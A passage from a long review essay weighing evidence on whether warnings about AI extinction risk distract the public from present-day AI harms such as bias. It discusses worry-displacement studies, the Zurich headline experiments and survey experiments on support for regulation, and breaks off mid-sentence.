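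One objection to a rule like this is that anyone could block anything by alleging a big enough disaster. Price accepts that the rule needs some protection against this, and would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

Price shows that *Nature* was too quick to dismiss the risk, but his rule covers only when a risk deserves some attention, not how much it deserves or how that attention affects other risks. The editors could accept the rule and still think that warnings of doom encourage investment and weaken the case for regulation. Mollick takes the risk seriously and still complains that it is taking over the conversation.

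Price has less to say about that complaint. He argues that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, that decisions made now may limit later choices, and that limited time and money are a reason for a coordinated approach. This is sensible advice on dividing resources, but the critics complain that nobody is following it.

### Does a new worry push out an old one?

Researchers have tested the premise of limited attention on other issues, most thoroughly on climate change. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", a limited emotional capacity in which a new fear displaces an old one. She used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to confirm it, because economic troubles appeared to displace concern about the climate, and more people doubted that climate change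 was real or serious.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test, since an enormous new threat arrived within weeks. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. Ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

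What people talked about changed much more. In a collection of almost 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months.

Other events between the two surveys could have hidden some displacement of worry. School climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions might all have raised concern about climate change just as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, partly because the views of people who had heard of the strikes or the fires changed no differently from the views of people who hadn't.

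Sisco and colleagues found the same split between attention and worry in three countries, with more data. An early presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities, 5,000 more from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As daily cases rose, people in the six cities reported thinking slightly less about climate change and worrying slightly more about it. The changes were tiny, so they are better evidence against a large displacement of worry than for a real increase.

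In the American sample, people who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about other things, to varying degrees. In the tables published with the first version of the study, each extra point of worry about the virus went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, 0.17 more about the economy and only 0.07 more about immigration. These figures adjust for political party, ideology, age and income, but not for temperament, and some people worry more than others. However, when the same person became more worried about the virus, their worry about the climate also tended to rise, which temperament can't explain so easily. In the six cities, people more worried about COVID-19 were also more supportive of climate policies.

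Neither team had an obvious reason to want the hypothesis to fail, because Whitmarsh, a member of the British team, had earlier found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and Weber herself worked with Sisco.

The evidence is mixed. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, analysed tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative, with fewer expressions of fear and anger. They take this as support for the finite pool of worry. But the people who tweet about the climate when cases are high may not be the same ones who do so when cases are low, so the mood of the tweets could change without anyone's feelings changing. Surveys avoid that problem when they follow the same people, but asking people about climate change reminds them to worry about it in a way that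 reading a newspaper full of pandemic news doesn't.

Explicitly linking two threats may help a little. In four survey experiments, Bergquist and colleagues gave some respondents a text about COVID-19 alone and others a text comparing it with climate change, as two problems that grow exponentially and need early action. Across the four experiments together, the comparison raised worry about climate change by 0.085 standard deviations, a very small effect that did not appear consistently in the individual surveys. Only the comparison text mentioned climate change, so the reminder alone might account for some of the effect.

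### When a small measure displaces a large one

Evidence of displacement is much stronger for policy support than for worry. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested whether an easy green measure would make people less willing to accept a hard one. The hard measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easy one was a rule that electricity companies enrol customers in renewable energy plans by default but let them opt out, a kind of gentle push that economists call a nudge.

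In one experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. When they could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, 70% chose the tax. When they could also choose the nudge, support for the tax fell to 55%, even though they could choose both. A repeat with 800 people found smaller drops, of eight or nine points, which could have been due to chance.

Another experiment, with 802 people, tested whether a nudge reduces support for a tax only when both address the same problem. The researchers described the tax less attractively this time, so support started lower, at 45%. It fell to 26% when people were also offered the green energy nudge, but was 44% when they were instead offered a nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan. Only the related measure reduced support for the tax, which is the reverse of Alexander's rule that related causes help each other.

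The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. In their last experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60% to 72% and hardly changed support for the nudge. The decisions were hypothetical, but a real legislator could plausibly reason the same way.

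### Which of these cases is like AI?

COVID-19 and climate change have different causes, and different experts and ministries deal with them. Extinction warnings and complaints of biased software both concern AI, so they compete for the same technology reporters and committees. Warnings of extinction could therefore take more attention from bias than COVID-19 took from climate change. But worry should also spread more easily between two dangers of one technology, if Alexander and Mowshowitz are right. Sisco and colleagues found that similarity explained only part of the link between worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change, so this expectation is reasonable, but the climate studies haven't tested it.

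People have also had longer to form opinions about climate change than about most AI harms, such as those from hiring algorithms. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry after years in which they formed stable opinions about it. Newer and vaguer worries about AI harms might fade during a year of headlines about the end of the world, even if worry about the climate lasted through a pandemic.

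The carbon tax experiments concern a weak solution, the nudge, that displaces a stronger one, the tax. A warning of extinction is not a solution, and if anything it makes AI seem less under control. The comparison with AI fits better once a government responds to the warning. Suppose it announces that companies will voluntarily test whether their most powerful models could help someone build biological weapons. Voters who hear that something is being done about AI might then lose interest in a law making employers liable for biased software, even though the tests have nothing to do with hiring. That depends on whether voters see AI as one problem or as two separate ones. The nudge and the tax were both meant to cut carbon emissions, whereas the tests and the liability law have little in common except that both concern AI.

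### Would agreement about the risks settle it?

Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's 2023 survey of policy, search and funding data, but Grunewald came to think that the question of distraction was unimportant. On this view, the two camps' underlying disagreement is about how large and how likely the risks are, and resolving it would also end the dispute over distraction. For example, no serious person would let fears of a Mayan doomsday into a policy debate, even if the policies attached to them were good.

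Much of the critics' writing fits this diagnosis. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts job losses, bias and concentrated power ahead of existential risk because, after 60 years, none of the developments that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, had appeared. That judgement was based on the evidence in December 2025, and new evidence could overturn it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists one speaker's complaint that speculation obscures present harms alongside several attempts to explain the fear away, for example as a product of fiction or male status anxiety.

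Calling concern about existential risk a distraction means claiming that it takes attention from present harms and judging that it matters less than they do. Agreement on the risks would settle only the judgement. If everyone believed that the chance of extinction was one in five, a legislature might spend its whole session on it and drop a bill requiring bias audits. Hardly anyone would call that a distraction, but the people rejected by biased software would still have lost the audits. If everyone agreed instead that the chance was negligible, the extinction warnings of 2023 might still have helped to pass audit rules by making voters suspicious of AI, and those rules would be just as useful even though the fear was mistaken.

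Legislators can't wait for researchers to agree on how dangerous AI is. Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most eminent researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, as Swoboda and colleagues observe. Whether warnings about existential risk distract people from present-day harms is easier to make progress on, because researchers can test a warning's effect in a survey experiment without deciding whether the warning is true.

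## Three experiments that tested the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim by running an experiment three times in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people in total. They published the results in PNAS in April 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

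There was little earlier evidence. Two weeks after the last of the three experiments went out to respondents, the mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, called distraction an empirical question that nobody had answered. He knew of only two preliminary studies. One was Grunewald's survey of policy, search and funding data, and the other was a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which reading about AI safety made people more supportive of dealing with ethical problems. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, therefore slightly overstates the Zurich study's novelty when it calls the study the first to deliver systematic data.

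### What people read and what they rated

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the data. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and allowed each person to take part only once.

| | Date (2024) | Respondents | What they rated | Statements per type of outcome |
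|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) | One, chosen at random |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1–10) | One, chosen at random |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5 and 1–10), likelihood and impact (1–10) | All, in random order |

Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines of text, and the fourth, the control, read none. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about what Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks (the present-day harms of earlier sections), and the third's were about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

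Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and others had described four stories about AI in another article, which the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises. The existential headlines match the story in which future systems escape human control, and the immediate headlines match the one in which AI is already doing damage, for example through deepfakes.

After reading, everyone rated statements about existential harms, present-day harms and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a rating Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They then realised that the question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be. The question also mixes what AI can do with what it will do. Someone who thinks AI could easily reject job applicants by race, but expects the law to stop employers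 from using it that way, could reasonably give a high or a low score.

Study 2 therefore replaced the question with two others. Participants rated each outcome's likelihood within the next ten years and its impact, meaning how significant its effects would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions, partly to repeat the earlier studies and partly to see how much people's answers differed from one question to another.

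Strictly, the ratings measure beliefs about what AI will do. The article describes the results as concern and worry, but none of these questions was about how worried people were. A person can think that AI is likely to put translators out of work, and that this would be serious for the translators, without worrying about it. The ratings are still closer to concern than to attention, salience or support.

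Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. Ratings of existential harms formed one group and ratings of present-day harms formed another, so respondents seem to see two kinds of risk rather than the continuum Kasirzadeh sees. Beliefs about one kind could still influence beliefs about the other.

### What the headlines changed

The table below shows how much higher or lower people rated each kind of harm if they had read the existential headlines. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted P values are higher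 because they correct for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential harms | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present-day harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
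| Capability, present-day harms | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present-day harms | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present-day harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present-day harms | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present-day harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present-day harms | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

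(A P value of 0.00 is one that rounds to zero, so it is below 0.005.)

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. This is a useful check, because if the headlines had not changed even that belief, their failure to change others would mean little. The effect was modest, at 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the largest possible difference.

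Six of the seven estimates for present-day harms are positive, whereas a strong distraction effect should have made most of them negative. The estimates are not independent, because several come from the same study, and only the rise in Study 1 is significant after adjustment. The rise in Study 3 was two-thirds as large on the same scale and could be due to chance. So there is some evidence of positive spillover, but it comes mainly from the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust.

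The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which is close to 5% of the scale, about as large as the rise in Study 1. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but a result at 0.049 would have been hardly any stronger. In the same study, the existential headlines seemed to make people think present-day harms more likely, though the evidence for this was weak after adjustment.

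If both changes were real, one explanation could be that after reading five headlines about the end of humanity, people find biased hiring software at least as probable as before, but less important by comparison. Critics could fairly call that distraction, because people who still believe AI discriminates may come to see discrimination as a small matter. But this is conjecture, and the fall did not recur in Study 3.

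### Reading a null result

Study 3 found no significant effect on the perceived impact of present-day harms, but that doesn't prove there was none. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero. With a P value of 0.45 they wouldn't be surprising, but they might be equally unsurprising if the true effect were a small fall. An experiment on 20 people would rarely detect a fall that small, even if it were real. Working out which effects the data can rule out is more informative.

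The article's main text doesn't give that range for the impact estimate. The following calculation is a rough substitute based on the two published numbers, and is not a result that Hoes and Gilardi report:

1. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to the next.)
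2. The estimate is 0.11, so the standard error is 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 gives −0.18 to 0.40.

Study 3 is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.18 points to a rise of about 0.40, including no effect, but not with a fall as large as the 0.42 in Study 2. A fall of 0.18 points is 2% of the scale's nine-point range, so the study is good evidence against a large immediate drop.

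To show that the headlines "do not" lower the rating, researchers would have to state in advance the smallest fall that would matter, then show that the interval excludes falls of that size or larger. The main text doesn't give such a threshold. Study 3 would meet a threshold of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

The same method gives a rough interval for Study 2. Its P value is below 0.005, so the estimate is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero and the interval is no wider than −0.71 to −0.13. It barely overlaps with the interval from Study 3. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, at least two and a half times the standard error of that difference, and chance alone would seldom produce such a gap between two studies of the same effect. (It is less surprising as the most striking contrast in a table with several.)

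But the studies may not have measured the same effect. Half the respondents in Study 2 were British, while those in Study 3 were American. Respondents in Study 2 also rated only one present-day harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them, and a single harm might look smaller beside a statement about catastrophe than a long list does. Separate results for the two countries would help to test whether nationality explains the difference, but the main text doesn't give them.

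Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its result didn't depend on which statement each person happened to see, but Study 2 still counts. A plain average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale. Both studies offer little support for the claim that five headlines can make people care much less about bias, though they may slightly reduce how serious people think it is.

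### How far the title goes beyond the results

Hoes and Gilardi discuss their regressions carefully, writing that they do not find "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction and mentioning the fall in Study 2. The article's title omits this qualification. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes took an intermediate position, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, which fits the data better than the title does.

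The second main finding was that people rated present-day harms above existential ones in capability and likelihood, and about equally in impact. This ranking is little evidence about distraction, though the article and the press release both present it as reassuring. Only a difference between the groups can show distraction. Suppose the average rating for biased decisions fell from 8 to 7 after people read about extinction, while the rating for extinction rose from 4 to 5. Bias would still be rated well above extinction, even though the headlines had drawn concern away from it.

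Mowshowitz, in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, overstated the result by calling it "rather definitive". None of the increases in concern about immediate risks in Study 3 is significant after adjustment, but he read the article's chart as showing that existential headlines clearly increased that concern. He was right that people can think extinction less likely than bias and still worry about it more, because it would be far worse. He disliked Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but took it to mean that any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

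Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who argued in 2023 that extinction was not an urgent priority, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought that the worry about coalitions had not come true either. His admission is to his credit, but it adds nothing to the experimental evidence because he changed his mind before the paper appeared.

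### The limits of five headlines

Respondents read a few headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. The effect could fade within days or build up over a year of similar stories. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied a longer exposure, an event at Harvard University, but one of its questions repeated the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, which doesn't mention present-day harms. To measure lasting distraction, researchers would need to ask the same people about bias or fraud again weeks later.

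By February 2024, anyone in the control group who followed the news had also been hearing about extinction for most of a year, from Hinton's resignation to the summit at Bletchley Park. If those warnings had already made biased software seem less important, they had probably done so in all four groups, and the experiment could not detect it. The experiment compared the usual amount of extinction news with the usual amount plus five headlines. Spillover, as defined, is the difference between high and low attention to existential risk, which is a much bigger contrast.

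The Zurich experiments did not test attention, because the researchers decided what people read. At home, the same person might click on a story about a rogue superintelligence and never reach one about a wrongful arrest. The climate studies found that attention to one threat fell when another arrived, while worry mostly held steady. If AI is similar, the Zurich experiments were unlikely to detect distraction.

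The choice of Prolific matters less than it may seem, because a sample that is unusually worried or unusually calm can still give a fair estimate of the effect of headlines if its members react to them much as other people would. People who sign up for online surveys are not a random sample of the public, and levels of concern can differ a lot between groups. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

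That condition may fail for people with strong views or special responsibilities. One reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that the result might hold for people with a superficial interest in AI, but said that committed members of each camp could be very dismissive of the other's concerns. A civil servant who spends a year working on extinction risk is also in a different position from someone who reads five headlines about it. The distraction hypothesis is partly about people like that civil servant, and we can learn little about them from a sample of the general public.

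Real stories about extinction and stories about bias may come from different newspapers and differ in tone. Rewriting the headlines with ChatGPT gave them a uniform style, which removed most of that difference, but it also left less overlap between the two topics than in much of what people actually read. The open letter of March 2023, for example, also called for audits and liability, and news reports about the warnings often quoted critics who brought up present-day harms. Such mixed warnings might draw more attention to present-day harms than the experimental headlines did, because they mention those harms directly.

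### Adding a story and replacing one

Comparing readers with people who read nothing also makes it harder to tell why ratings changed. The rise in Study 1 might come from the threat of extinction or just from having thought about AI. The group that read about AI's benefits also thought about AI, so it could help separate these explanations, but the main text gives no regression results for that group.

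*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, used more informative comparisons. One group spent about six minutes co-writing a personalised account in which funding cuts had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. A second group did a similar writing exercise with no policy content, to reveal any effect of the exercise itself. A third read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured, which was meant to encourage support for science. If people were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, that story should have prompted them to do so too.

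The Zurich design would have been better with an equivalent of the second group, reading five headlines about gardening, but this still would not have settled the critics' complaint about news coverage. A newspaper with limited space may run a story about extinction in place of one about facial recognition. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing (or about gardening) measures the effect of adding the extinction story, but not the effect of losing the facial recognition story.

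An experiment with three groups could measure both effects. The first group would read five headlines about present-day harms, the second would read the same five plus five about extinction, and the third would read two about present-day harms and three about extinction. If the second group rated present-day harms lower than the first did, that would mean fear of extinction was displacing concern about present-day harms. If only the third group rated them lower, that would suggest the drop came from reading fewer headlines about those harms.

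The Zurich studies included an extreme version of replacement, since one group read only about existential risks and another only about immediate ones. Mowshowitz read the Study 3 chart of both groups' average ratings as showing that the existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as the immediate headlines did. If a formal comparison confirmed that, even replacing every story about present-day harms would not have lowered these ratings in the short run. But participants rated only statements that the researchers chose. A reader who never learns of Robert Williams's arrest may still agree that AI can be biased without knowing that the local police use facial recognition.

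The same data could test the reverse effect, whether reading about present-day harms makes people take existential risk less seriously. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the paper's conclusion doesn't cover this. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, found that calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. This may explain why Hoes and Gilardi focused on the effect of existential warnings.

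### The petition and the policy questions

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but the article's main text gives results for only a few. The others included whether respondents supported a petition for responsible AI development, whether they signed it, and, from Study 2, whether they supported AI governance and policies. Respondents also ranked outcomes by impact and likelihood, and rated the importance of other social issues.

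Neither the main text nor the press release gives the results for the petition or the policy questions. The data and code are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, and the supplementary appendix includes a "populated" analysis plan, in which researchers normally report on everything they promised to test. There is no sign that the researchers meant to hide anything. The article is short and concentrates on a single hypothesis, and Study 3 left out the petition and policy questions to focus on the three ratings. Still, the article's title is weak evidence about support for accountability measures, because the published argument for it does not use the answers about policy.

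Those answers matter because beliefs and policy support can change separately. Someone who has read about extinction might rate biased hiring software the same as before but decide that lawmakers should deal with superintelligence first. That change would not show up in the three ratings, but it could show up in answers about a specific law.

The petition would not be an ideal test either. "Responsible AI development" can mean preventing discrimination or preventing human extinction, so if the existential headlines led more people to sign, they might have signed to prevent extinction. A fall in signatures would be easier to interpret, because it would count against the idea that fear of AI makes people want more control over it. A better test would measure support separately for bias audits, employers' liability and limits on the most powerful models. Message tests such as the one in *From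 Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) deal more directly with what moves people to act.

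## Whether fear of catastrophe raises support for regulation

People who read that AI might end civilisation could want more regulation of every kind of AI, want only rules against the catastrophe, or give up on rules because the danger seems too big for regulation to handle. The Zurich experiments can't distinguish these reactions because their main results are about beliefs, not policies. A direct test would be to warn a random half of a sample about catastrophe, then ask everyone whether they support an accountability measure. Most experiments on AI messages have done only one of these two things, and some have done neither.

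### Fear, hope and a federal regulator

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

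The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the existential risk from AI the top score of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Roniger also asked whether people wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. All three articles raised support significantly. Readers of the hopeful article, not the fearful one, had the highest average support, though the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance.

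Roniger suggests that people support regulation more when they expect it to work. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith in regulation, which offset the effect of feeling less afraid. Fear still seemed to raise support, since frightened people tended to want regulation more. However, Roniger randomised the articles, not the emotions, so the people who felt most afraid may already have been the most supportive of regulation. She wrote the articles herself and accepts that they probably differed in more than emotional tone. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

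Fear had more influence on support for a drastic measure, a six-month pause on some AI development. The fearful article had the strongest effect on views of the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of it.

Neither an agency modelled on the FDA nor a pause on new AI systems is an accountability measure. The agency could keep a biased hiring program off the market, or it could assign all its staff to checking whether new models help people build weapons, and its supporters may have either job in mind. A pause would not help an applicant whom existing software has already rejected.

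Support for an agency of this kind was also high before anyone read an article. In the 2023 poll whose wording Roniger borrowed, 70% of American adults favoured regulating AI this way and 21% did not. A warning therefore had less room to raise support than it would have had for a less popular measure.

Very short warnings may do little to change opinions. In an experiment published in 2021, some Americans read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence.

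### Articles about more ordinary risks

Researchers at Georgia State University tested a wider set of dangers in a May 2024 experiment, which they published in *Science Communication* the next year. All 3,165 American respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then answered the questions, while the others first read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, education and public safety. The negative one warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, more surveillance, and students who never learn to write. Most of these are present-day harms or similar to them, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary AI risks than about extinction.

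On a scale from 1 to 7, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points. It raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI's development by only 0.21 points (P = 0.008), or 3.5% of the largest possible difference. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 points without significantly reducing demand for regulation.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. They may therefore have compared fairly careful readers with a mixture of careful and careless people. Careful readers may value regulation more to begin with, and the effect on support for regulation, 0.21, is small enough for that difference to matter. The difference can't explain the results on development, where the two articles moved opinion in opposite directions.

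The regulation question, like Roniger's, was general. It was about the "further development" of AI, and someone could say this needs strict federal control without having any view on who should pay when a facial recognition error puts the wrong man in jail.

### Job losses and a real petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied action as well as opinion. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, rather than about extinction. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version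 combined the two.

In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

However, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, and by similar amounts. A gloomy message can apparently persuade people that politicians should act without winning them over to any particular policy. In the distraction debate, a rise in general demand for intervention is therefore poor evidence that support for bias audits has risen.

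Battiston and colleagues also offered a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org, one matching each statement. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement, which had most increased demand for intervention, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The other two statements lowered it by 3.0 and 3.5 points.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. The survey company made the researchers put the link at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they couldn't tell whether pessimism narrows or widens the gap between intention and action.

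When the team questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer made a detectable difference to demand for intervention (P = 0.80). The follow-up sample was smaller and could have missed a small effect, and an American presidential election and the fall of the German government took place between the two surveys. Still, any lasting influence from reading one statement is probably slight.

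Most of the nine policies in the experiment were economic, such as a minimum wage, a tax on robots and better unemployment benefits. Job loss is a present-day harm, so the experiment is relevant to part of the critics' concern. But unemployment benefits help people after they lose their jobs, without holding employers accountable for the software they used to decide whom to dismiss.

### Rules on bias

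The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, described in the methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In the later waves, respondents rated accountability measures: legally requiring companies to evaluate their AI products for bias every year, requiring them to publish independent audits of their training data, and giving citizens the right to sue over harm.

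The messages, however, were about how AI works and how it absorbs society's biases, and no group read about catastrophe. The published graphs also cover only what people understood. For example, a message comparing AI to an amplifier of bias lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4% relative to the control group. Someone can learn that hiring software is biased and still not want employers to face lawsuits, so the results on understanding can't replace the missing results on policy.

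The table compares the four sets of experiments.

| What people read about | Respondents | Policy in the question | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by future AI | 1,200 in the US | An FDA-style regulator; a six-month pause | More support for a regulator after all three articles; strongest effect on a pause from the fearful one |
| Errors, surveillance and other ordinary risks | 3,165 in the US | Federal regulation of AI development | +0.21 on a 7-point scale |
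| Lost jobs and worse working conditions | 11,418 in the US, Germany and Italy | Any intervention; nine mostly economic policies | +6.7 points for intervention; no clear effect on particular policies |
| Bias | 7,867 in the US | Bias evaluations, data audits, a right to sue | Effects on understanding only |

None of these studies combines a warning of catastrophe with a question about bias or liability. Friedrich's 2023 experiment came closer, but it measured support for dealing with ethical problems, which is vaguer than support for a specific rule. The claim that fear of extinction helps to pass accountability measures therefore depends on the assumption that people who want AI regulated in general will also want these measures. That is plausible for someone who wants a new agency with wide powers, but less so for someone who wants a pause.

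The FrameWorks Institute thinks that fear of catastrophe hinders action on AI. According to its main brief, people who picture AI as humanity's rival find it harder to see how human biases get into the technology. In August 2023 its researchers ran six focus groups of six people each. When they explained that AI finds patterns in data and has no consciousness, participants who had worried about a takeover seemed reassured and began to talk about how people could control the technology. The institute concludes that, with their "existential fears pushed to the background", people can concentrate on what is within their power.

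This claim adds a mechanism to the distraction hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The explanation both calmed and informed people, so the conversation may have improved because of the information rather than the calm. FrameWorks also found in its surveys that defining AI as data processing was not enough by itself to make people see that it could be biased. If fear had been the main obstacle, a definition that dispels fear should have done more.

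### Why people who fear both risks prove little

Surveys on this question are easier to find than experiments, and they fairly consistently show that people who fear AI more are also more supportive of regulating it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 Americans in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and to support banning advanced systems. Support for both measures was also higher among people who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies or AI itself.

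Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern among 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil. In December 2025 they asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often, and this preference was stronger among those who thought AI risky. The preference held for AI in workplaces and policing as well as in warfare, which makes the study more relevant to present-day harms than a question about pausing AI. But the researchers randomised the proposals, not people's fears, so they could show that a safety aim attracts support but not that fear is the reason.

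*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) gives a more elaborate analysis, based on telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Respondents answered questions about their politics, their interest in AI and their worries, including whether AI would become uncontrollable and whether it would spread misinformation. The policy question asked for a yes or no on whether there should be legal requirements for AI.

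Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to these answers. This is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one answer to another if the first helps to predict the second. The answers with arrows pointing to a given answer are its "parents", and the probability of any full set of answers is a product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or too weak. The second link exists partly because the two questions are nearly the same, since someone who finds the EU's rules too strict is likely to be wary of legal requirements in general.

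The arrows look like causes, but the data alone often can't determine which way they point. With just two answers, fear and support, the rules of probability give

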